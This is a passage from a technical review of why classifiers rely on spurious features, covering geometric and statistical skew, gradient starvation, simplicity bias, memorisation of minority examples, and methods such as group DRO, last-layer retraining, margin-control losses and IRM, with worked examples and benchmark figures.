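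$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)\,B}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|}\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{M\ln(t+1)}\right),\qquad c=\frac{2(2M-1)}{B^2}$$

where $M$ is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives to any training example. The bound is therefore weak if the spurious feature is faint, or if some training examples are much easier than others.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved similar bounds for the logistic loss on the four points. Solving that case numerically at $p=0.9$ gives a ratio of 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$, almost the same as for the exponential loss.

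*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes a comparable sequence in a two-layer nonlinear network. The network first learns the spurious feature exponentially fast. The majority examples then have large margins and small gradients, which slows learning and suppresses the true signal. If the minority's share of the data shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the signal if the spurious feature were absent. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the signal but does not forget the spurious feature. The background weight in the four-point solution also persists, although the XOR signal is harder to learn than anything in an easy task.

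### Copying examples without moving them

Ordinary datasets can have both skews at once, so when a network fails on such a dataset, we can't tell which skew caused the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by copying training examples, which changes the group counts but not the max-margin classifier.

The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They started with 30,000 MNIST images and made two versions of each, adding a channel that was either blank or filled with one constant brightness. The channel agreed with the label in one version and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set. The agreeing and disagreeing groups contained the same digits, so neither was harder to fit, and the channel was uncorrelated with the label.

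They then added 270,000 random copies of majority images. The enlarged set had 330,000 images and a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority images, but every image in it also appeared in the control set. When the researchers changed the channel's brightness and its correlation with the label, a fully connected network trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set.

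The two sets differ in size, so if both networks made the standard 50 passes through their data, the one trained on the enlarged set took 5.5 times as many gradient steps. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce reliance on a spurious feature, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

The CIFAR-10 version used the ten patterns of coloured lines from the earlier experiment, one assigned to each class. The researchers made ten copies of each of 5,000 pictures, one with each pattern. This gave a control set of 50,000 pictures, in exactly a tenth of which the pattern matched the class. They then added 405,000 copies of the matching pictures. They describe the result as a ratio of 10 to 1, but their figures give 410,000 matching pictures to 45,000 others, or about 9 to 1.

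A ResNet trained on the enlarged set again relied more on the spurious feature than one trained on the control set. One sentence in the paper's appendix has this reversed, but the main text and the rest of the argument are clear. Accuracy was low overall because the models had only 5,000 distinct pictures to learn from.

The copying isolates the effect of group counts well, but it doesn't show that statistical skew is the only remaining cause of failure in networks. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 control set, which had neither geometric nor statistical skew, was not fully robust to changes in the lines either. They suspected causes specific to how neural networks train and learn representations, and later researchers tested this possibility directly.

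### Obesity and public transport

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for both skews in data about people. Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas (2019), in *Dataset for estimation of obesity levels based on eating habits*, published 2,111 records from Colombia, Peru and Mexico, each labelled with one of seven weight levels. They collected 23% of the records through a website and generated the other 77% with SMOTE, which creates new records by interpolating between existing ones.

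Nagarajan and colleagues left out the middle level and trained linear classifiers to separate the three lower levels from the three higher ones. Each record had 20 features, including height and weight, all scaled to between −1 and 1. They chose a preference for public transport as the spurious feature, which agreed with the label in about 47% of the original data. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave this feature a weight equal to only 0.008 of the total norm and classified every test record correctly.

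They then drew a biased training set in which the transport feature agreed with the label in 581 records and disagreed in 10. The max-margin classifier now gave the feature a weight of 0.12. Its accuracy was 99.5% on test records where transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. Because the classifier is max-margin, this failure comes from geometric skew rather than from stopping training too early.

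With the weights scaled to a norm of 1, a weight of 0.12 on transport was enough to lower accuracy by 42 points. When transport and label disagree, the model makes an error whenever the other features contribute less than 0.12 towards the correct answer. This happened in 43% of the test records where the two disagreed.

The task also breaks one of the five conditions. The supposedly invariant features include preferences for driving, motorcycling, cycling and walking. Anyone who prefers none of these must prefer public transport, so these features together determine the spurious one. The classifier may also have relied on the spurious feature through them, in which case the weight of 0.12 understates that reliance.

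To show statistical skew, the researchers built two more training sets of 500 records. Each had equal numbers of distinct records in the majority and minority groups, plus enough copies of majority records to raise that group's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. They trained a linear classifier on each set with the logistic loss for up to 10,000 passes, well after it had stopped making training errors. The weight on public transport approached its final value near zero very slowly, and more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

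At their learning rate of 0.01 and batch size of 32, 10,000 passes take about 160,000 steps, or $t\approx1{,}600$ on the scale of the four-point table. The theory would lead us to expect this slow progress. The experiment controls for geometry less tightly than the image experiments do, because the two groups had the same number of distinct records but not the same invariant features. Nagarajan and colleagues present the obesity task only as a demonstration and make no recommendations for such high-risk uses.

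### Oversampling the minority

Training for longer is the simplest response to statistical skew, but it is slow even on the four points and can make results worse elsewhere. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that longer training sometimes lowered a network's worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks. Geometric skew could explain this, because longer training would then bring the classifier closer to a biased solution.

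If the group labels are available, Nagarajan and colleagues recommend oversampling the minority group until both groups have equal weight in the loss, which sets $p$ to 0.5. On the four points, the majority and minority margins then follow the same equation, so the background weight stays at zero throughout training. The same holds in any easy task where the invariant features have the same distribution in both groups.

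Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, reported results that seem to count against this remedy. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the training data, the share of images that the network labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks with different random starting points (78%).

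They propose that this happens because weighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. This is harmless when the skew is purely statistical, since the max-margin classifier is already unbiased and oversampling only has to prevent the bias that would arise before training converges to it. With geometric skew, the benefit of oversampling should fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than groups, so their experiment doesn't directly test either prediction.

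Byrd and Lipton's finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that group sizes have an extremely long-lasting effect. The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. On the four points, the bias never changes a prediction within the training range, so ordinary test accuracy would not reveal it. But Byrd and Lipton also looked at images from the other eight classes and at random noise, and found no lasting relation to the weights there.

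Another way to keep reweighting effective is to use a loss whose tail falls more slowly than an exponential. *Contextures* (2025) explains that reweighted training ends at the max-margin classifier because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, and that a polynomial tail changes this. On the four points, such a loss would make oversampling more important. Without oversampling, if the loss fell like $1/m$, the ratio of background weight to shape weight at $p=0.9$ would settle at about 0.35 rather than decline to zero.

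### Weight decay

Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay, which requires no group labels. It adds a penalty such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, so the weights settle at a finite size. They argue that this speeds up convergence exponentially and leads to the max-margin solution in polynomial time.

Weight decay speeds up convergence, but to the minimum of the penalised loss, which for a fixed penalty is generally not the max-margin solution, as Soudry and colleagues note. *Regularization Matters* (2018) proves that, for both networks and linear models, the margin at this minimum approaches the largest possible as the penalty goes to zero. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much of the bias survives.

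We can calculate this for the four points with exponential loss. At the penalised minimum, the majority margin $u$ and the minority margin $v$ satisfy

$$u\,e^{u}=\frac{2p}{\lambda},\qquad v\,e^{v}=\frac{2(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

These are the resulting ratios at $p=0.9$, next to those from training without a penalty until $t=1/\lambda$:

| Penalty, $\lambda$ | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ with weight decay | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ without it, at $t=1/\lambda$ |
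|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.000001 | 0.092 | 0.083 |

Weight decay with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ has nearly the same effect as stopping training at $t=1/\lambda$, and gradient descent takes time of roughly that order to reach the penalised minimum. In this example, weight decay alone therefore offers little advantage over ordinary training, and a stronger penalty makes the bias worse.

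Combining the penalty with oversampling works better. When both groups count equally, $u$ and $v$ are the same and the background weight is zero for any penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the lost effect of their class weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed this only for balanced training data, which people don't usually need to reweight. According to *Contextures*, regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) cautions that keeping the weights influential in this way may not improve generalisation.

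## Other explanations, and failures that remain when both skews are removed

A ResNet trained without either skew still lost some accuracy under shift, so Nagarajan and colleagues suspected causes specific to neural networks. Other researchers proposed such explanations at about the same time, mostly for tasks that break at least one of the five conditions.

### A preference for simple boundaries

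Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple models. Researchers often credit it for neural networks' accuracy on new data, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that it also makes networks fragile. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate across five bands of the feature's values (a "5-slab"), the boundary needs four.

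Their main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which determined the label by itself. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once did not change its predictions and barely changed its scores. The same kinds of network could learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy on them when the linear feature was missing.

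The result was the same with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, could get 95.4% from the photographs alone.

In a further test, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature always did. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they had presumably memorised most of those the linear feature got wrong.

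Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many columns of noise. After a bounded number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Puli and colleagues object that this describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. The objection applies to the theorem, but Shah and colleagues continued their experiments until the networks had fitted nearly all the training data.

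Simplicity in this sense can't explain the digits experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, where a linear boundary is enough whether the classifier uses the invariant features or the spurious one. The skews don't explain why a network would ignore the photographs completely. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the max-margin classifier gives shape and background equal weight. In the slab dataset, a classifier that used all the features would have a much larger margin than the one the networks learned.

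It is also unclear how often spurious features in real data are the simple ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that they are, but their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to a natural photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They proposed a rigorous definition of the bias and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it.

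### Competition for the gradient

A network may neglect a useful feature because another one has already lowered the loss. Gradients shrink as margins grow, so once a strong feature classifies most examples confidently, little gradient is left for learning anything else. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formalised this idea. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the network's total response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

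$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature reduces what the network learns from the other. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, for networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their parameters.

In a small demonstration, a network was trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

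The square of cows and camels gives an idea of when starvation matters. These are the shape weights at $t=1{,}000$ under the exponential loss, starting from zero weights:

| Training set | Background feature ±1 | Background feature ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| No minority examples | 3.80 | 0.11 |
| 10% minority examples | 6.40 | 6.40 |

If the training data contains no minority of cows on sand and camels on grass, strengthening the background feature nearly eliminates learning about shape. When that minority is present, its examples keep producing a gradient until the shape weight is large enough to classify them, however strong the background is. Statistical skew and starvation both depend on shrinking gradients, but statistical skew requires unequal groups, whereas starvation is most severe when there is no minority. Varying the group sizes and the strength of the spurious feature separately could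 therefore distinguish the two.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's output:

$$\log(1+e^{-y f(x)}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

In the analysis behind spectral decoupling, the penalty makes each training example's effect on the weights independent of the others, so a strong feature no longer keeps the network from learning a weak one. On Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong and the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network given only greyscale digits reached 73.0%.

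They then tested the trained networks on blank images that showed only the colour. Both the ordinary and the decoupled network scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The decoupled network did better on coloured digits because it had also learned the neglected feature, shape, and was less confident about colour. This is good evidence for starvation. But the researchers used the test domain to choose the penalty, and the task's noisy labels violate the first of the five conditions.

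On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. Much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, because ordinary training reached 72.8% when Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay and stopped it early. They measured 81.4% for spectral decoupling.

### Memorising the exceptions

Minority examples prevent starvation only if the model must learn the invariant feature to fit them. A large network can memorise them instead. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in overparameterised models, which are much larger than needed to fit every training example.

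In one study, researchers trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, with a loss that gave every group equal weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error rate of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. The widest networks had no training errors, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

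Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In a simulation with 3,000 training examples, the invariant features were noisy, and the best rule based on them alone got about 16% of examples wrong, or roughly 480. The spurious features identified the spurious attribute almost perfectly, and that attribute disagreed with the label in 10% of examples, so a rule based on them left only 300 exceptions to memorise. Large models used the spurious features, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, a rule based on the spurious features would have left 1,500 exceptions, and larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

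Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for linear classifiers that have a noisy invariant feature, a spurious feature and many columns of pure noise. With enough noise columns, a classifier can use a training example's noise values to fit it while hardly affecting its score on any other example. Each example memorised this way adds to the weight norm. The squared norm therefore grows with the size of the minority if the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on the invariant feature. If the minority is at most 1 in 2,001 and the spurious feature is precise enough, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group.

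The account also predicts that discarding majority examples will help, because it leaves fewer hard majority cases to memorise, whereas reweighting the groups leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues cut the groups in CelebA to equal size, keeping only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than the narrow network's error when trained on all the data.

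Sagawa and colleagues' theory is close to the argument for geometric skew, since both involve comparing the norm needed to fit the minority with the norm needed to fit all the training examples. But in their theory the invariant feature is noisy, so the spurious feature supplies real information about the label. Their account would be incomplete if the same failure occurred with a perfect invariant feature and fewer parameters than training examples.

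### The same failure without overparameterisation

The noisy version of the four points that Puli and colleagues constructed is a task of this kind. Each example has 300 inputs:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

Here $y$ is both the label and the perfect invariant feature. The spurious feature $z$ agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, $B = 10$ sets the scale of $z$, and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise. The linear classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples but got less than 40% right once the correlation reversed.

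The researchers trained the classifier for 50,000 passes, and the training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$. Its accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples but about 30% on new minority examples, although it had fitted the minority perfectly in training. It had relied mainly on the spurious feature to classify the majority and used noise to fit the minority.

It can do this because random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose there are $k$ minority examples, and set the noise weights to

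$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i\in\text{minority}} y_i\,\delta_i$$

The sum includes each minority example's noise vector, whose squared length is about $d$, the number of noise columns, so that example's margin rises by about $\gamma d$. A majority example's noise vector is not in the sum, so its margin changes only by random overlaps of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. If $d$ is much larger than $k$, the classifier can correct its errors on minority examples without reducing the majority margins much.

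For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten of them minority examples, and 900 noise columns. A weight of 0.35 on the spurious feature adds 3.5 to each majority margin and subtracts 3.5 from each minority margin. Noise weights with a norm of 0.63 are enough to raise each minority margin by about 6, to around 2.5. They change a typical majority margin by only about 0.6, so with high probability every training example still has a margin of at least 1. This classifier has a norm of about 0.72, while the purely invariant rule has a norm of 1, so the invariant rule can't be the max-margin classifier, even though the model has only 902 weights to fit 1,000 examples. On a new minority example, the fitted noise no longer helps, and the lower-norm classifier has a margin of about −3.5.

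Puli and colleagues proved a general version. For large enough $n$, if

$$k < \frac{n}{10},\qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n),\qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

for certain constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, where $d$ now counts all the inputs, then with high probability the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the invariant one does. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. These conditions can hold with $d < n$, so the failure doesn't require overparameterisation. It does require enough noise columns for each minority example.

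The theorem may not explain the paper's own experiment, in which the model had fewer than 300 noise columns with which to fit a minority of about 100 examples. Using the spurious feature to give the majority a margin of 1 lowers the minority margins to −1. Raising them all by 2 takes noise weights with a norm of at least about $2\sqrt{100/298} \approx 1.16$, which is more than the invariant rule's norm of 1. A mixture of the two rules could still have a smaller norm than either, but some of the failure in this run may have come from training that was still far from the max-margin direction, which would make it partly a case of statistical skew.

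Puli and colleagues group the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues with work that treats overparameterisation as a cause of shortcut learning, and describe its linear models as overparameterised. The paper's digits task, with 50,000 random features per image, is close to that description. But Nagarajan and colleagues called their results "agnostic" about the role of overparameterisation, which describes the theory more accurately. The bounds on the spurious weight require only separable data and a minority that is easy to fit, and the max-margin classifier for obesity failed with 20 features and 591 training records.

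The mechanism that Puli and colleagues describe can be seen as a form of geometric skew. If we count the noise columns among the features whose distribution never changes, their task meets the five conditions, and the noise makes the minority easy to fit. Their theorem adds a guarantee of serious failure. Nagarajan and colleagues bounded the weight on the spurious feature, but a classifier can give that feature a positive weight without making any errors, as Puli and colleagues show with an example that has 100% test accuracy.

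### Equal margins instead of large ones

The max-margin classifier requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows some to be much larger than others. In the worked example, the majority margins were around 3.5 and the minority margins around 2.5. The invariant rule gives every example the same margin, because $y \cdot y = 1$ in both groups. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed training for equal margins.

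When there are fewer input features ($d$) than training examples ($n$), equal margins are enough to identify the invariant rule. Requiring every training example to have a margin of exactly $b$ gives $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknown weights. A weight of $b$ on the invariant feature and zero on everything else satisfies every equation, and with random noise and $d < n$ there is almost surely no other solution. When there are more features than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them use noise or the spurious feature.

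The logistic loss always falls as a margin grows, so it doesn't favour equal margins. Puli and colleagues designed "margin control" losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. They tried four:

- $\sigma$-damp multiplies the model's output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$, where $T$ is a constant that the user sets. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the damped value at that point.)
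- $\sigma$-stitch is the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond it.
- Marg-log adds the penalty $\lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)$ to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling adds a penalty proportional to $f(x)^2$.

Spectral decoupling came from the theory of gradient starvation, but its tendency to equalise margins may better explain why it works. The loss on each example depends only on its margin and has a single minimum, so every example has the same target margin. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}f(x)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, that target is about 3.4. Puli and colleagues also note that spectral decoupling works on their linear task, even though the task violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

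They compared the four losses with ordinary training and two methods that train a second model after using a first to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice gives those examples more weight, and Correct-n-Contrast trains the second model to represent examples of the same class similarly across the guessed groups. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used CivilComments, where the model has to recognise toxic online comments and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. None of the methods had group labels for the training data. These are the worst-group accuracies, first with group labels available in the validation data for choosing settings, and then without any:

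| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation groups known** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 68.0% | 68.8% |
| Margin control (range of four) | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| **No group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
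| Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Margin control (range of four) | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss did better than ordinary training on every dataset, and the advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. However, each figure is an average of only two runs, and some varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points for ordinary training on CelebA with validation groups.

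The link to the theory is also looser than the results might suggest. These networks are overparameterised, so equal margins don't single out the invariant feature. The researchers also trained them with weight decay, and they set the loss parameters separately for each class because the classes differed in size.

One observation about ordinary training on CelebA does support the idea. Changing the learning rate and weight decay altered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model was trained with large values of both and stopped after 13 passes, when its losses on the majority and minority groups were similar. Puli and colleagues suggest that the large values made training too unstable for the margins to grow far apart.

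### A gap without nameable spurious correlations

Several of these mechanisms can operate together in a nonlinear network. The failure in the XOR task, for example, resembles both simplicity bias and gradient starvation, and also depends on the minority's share of the data. Changing only one of these factors in an experiment may change the size of the failure, but that would not show that the others are irrelevant.

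Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, tested whether spurious correlations explain the whole gap between ID and OOD accuracy. If they do, careful data augmentation and class balancing should be able to close it. The researchers built a dataset without any source of spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors (properties a person could name, such as an object's colour or background). Classifiers trained on it still did worse out of distribution.

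The result counts against the idea that balancing a dataset's nameable properties is enough to make a classifier robust. It doesn't contradict Nagarajan and colleagues, whose claim that the skews are necessary for failure covers only linear classifiers learning easy tasks.

Lynch and colleagues showed that a gap remains, but not what causes it. It may come from spurious correlations with patterns that nobody can name, like the random pixels in the experiment with many weak cues, or it may have nothing to do with correlation. Balancing the training set would not have prevented the failures at new camera-trap locations or with the brighter line in the blue channel, because the test images contained values that the training images never had.

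## Training methods meant to prevent these failures

Methods for OOD generalisation differ in the extra labels they require. Some need a group label for every training example, such as "cow on sand". Others need only a domain label, such as the country where a photograph was taken, and a few need neither. Group labels are the most informative, but they are also the hardest to get because someone has to identify the spurious feature before anyone can label it.

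### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g]$$

The algorithm trains on all groups at each step, but gives more weight to those with high recent losses. Like oversampling, this removes statistical skew on the four points of the cows and camels square.

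Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the training loss is close to zero for every group, even if the network does badly on new examples from the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a weight-decay penalty strong enough to stop the network from fitting everything. With this penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM with strong weight decay.

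They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and the user sets the constant $C$. With $C=1$, this adds 0.1 to the loss of a group of 100 and 0.01 to that of a group of 10,000, so the smaller group needs a lower original loss to reach the same adjusted loss. The balanced margins proposed for geometric skew follow a similar idea.

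Group DRO protects only the groups on its list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any number of groups, omitting some group either brings no improvement over ERM or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. With two groups, this follows because ERM minimises the weighted average of the two risks, so any rule with a lower risk on the listed group must have a higher risk on the other.

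This possible harm did not appear in their test on toxic online comments. They gave each method labels for one identity at a time (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim) and measured its worst accuracy across all identities. Group DRO scored 62.9% to 66.7%, and ERM scored 48.0%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), needs group labels for only a small part of the data. It has three steps:

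1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Collect a small set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not seen.
3. Freeze the network except for its last layer, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

The method assumes that the network has already learned the invariant feature and that its last layer merely gives too much weight to the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about as good as the best group DRO results.

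Other methods try to do without group labels in training, but often use them to choose settings such as the learning rate. These are worst-group accuracies from the comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| DFR | None | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| MARLA | None | 90.1% | 82.8% |
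| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| MARLA | Choosing settings | 90.7% | 85.0% |

AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model predicted poorly. MARLA, which Gourabathina and colleagues developed, finds the few directions in the network's features along which low-confidence examples vary most and corrects the classifier only along those.

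Just Train Twice did 33 points better on CelebA when its settings were chosen using group labels. Part of that difference may come from implementation, since Gourabathina and colleagues themselves ran the version without labels but took the other figures from earlier work. But Puli and colleagues also found a gap of about 22 points.

All the networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained theirs from scratch, and DFR without group labels then reached only 31.6% on Waterbirds, slightly below ERM's 32.2%. One likely reason is that retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already has, and 4,795 bird pictures may be too few to learn good ones.

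### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, uses domain labels. It splits the model into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$, and requires that the same $w$ be the best possible choice in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

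Animals stand on their usual background 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. If $\Phi$ passes on only the background, the best classifier gives odds of 4 to 1 in the first country and 9 to 1 in the second. No single $w$ is best in both, so the constraint rules out this $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ passes on only the shape, the best classifier is as confident as possible in both countries, so the same $w$ is best in both and the constraint holds.

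The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's scores. The penalty is zero if slightly scaling those scores up or down would not lower the loss in any domain.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM on data where the invariant and spurious features are both noisy copies of the label. For linear models, IRM finds the best invariant classifier if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions and the domains differ enough. With fewer domains, it finds a classifier that relies on spurious features.

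For example, suppose two spurious features have the same noise in every domain, and their average values for cows are (2, 1) in one domain and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for camels. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the domains, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. A third domain with averages of (2, 2) for cows would reveal that it isn't, because the sum would average 4 there. Photograph backgrounds have far more pixels than datasets have training domains, so similar combinations of background features can go undetected.

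For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves like the best invariant classifier on nearly all the training data. In domains far enough from the training domains, it behaves like a classifier trained with ERM.

IRM also has trouble with easy tasks, where the invariant feature has no noise. On the four points, a rule with a weight of 15 on shape and 5 on background has margins of 20 on the majority and 10 on the minority. The logistic loss is almost flat at these margins, so the penalty terms in both countries are below $10^{-8}$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. The rule still fails if the background feature becomes more than three times as strong as in training. This helps to explain why IRM was no better than ERM on the version of Colored MNIST where the digit determines the label.

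### DomainBed and the sources of error

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM, group DRO and other specialised methods with ERM in a common test suite called DomainBed. When they tuned ERM as carefully as the other methods, none of those methods did significantly better than ERM on the realistic datasets. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used different networks, settings and ways of choosing the final model. Ye and colleagues, who separated diversity shift from correlation shift, also found no method that beat ERM on both.

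This is strong evidence against claims of general improvement, though it doesn't mean ERM is robust. Nagarajan and colleagues take it as a sign that the field may not yet have found a substantial improvement over ERM. But Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, consider only one of the suite's seven datasets realistic. That dataset consists of camera-trap pictures, and its mix of species differs between locations.

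Galstyan and colleagues wanted to know where the methods fail, so they split a model's error on new domains into four parts. They treat the last hidden layer as the model's features and the final linear layer as its classifier, and measure four error rates:

- $e'_0$ is the model's error on the training domains.
- $e'_1$ is the lowest error on the new domains that any linear classifier could reach with the model's features.
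- $e'_2$ is the error on the new domains of a classifier fitted to the training and new domains together.
- $e'_3$ is the model's actual error on the new domains.

The total is then

$$e'_3=e'_0+(e'_1-e'_0)+(e'_2-e'_1)+(e'_3-e'_2)$$

A large $e'_1-e'_0$ means the features have lost information about the new domains. A large $e'_2-e'_1$ means the features are informative, but no single classifier works for both old and new domains. A large $e'_3-e'_2$ means such a classifier exists, but training did not find it.

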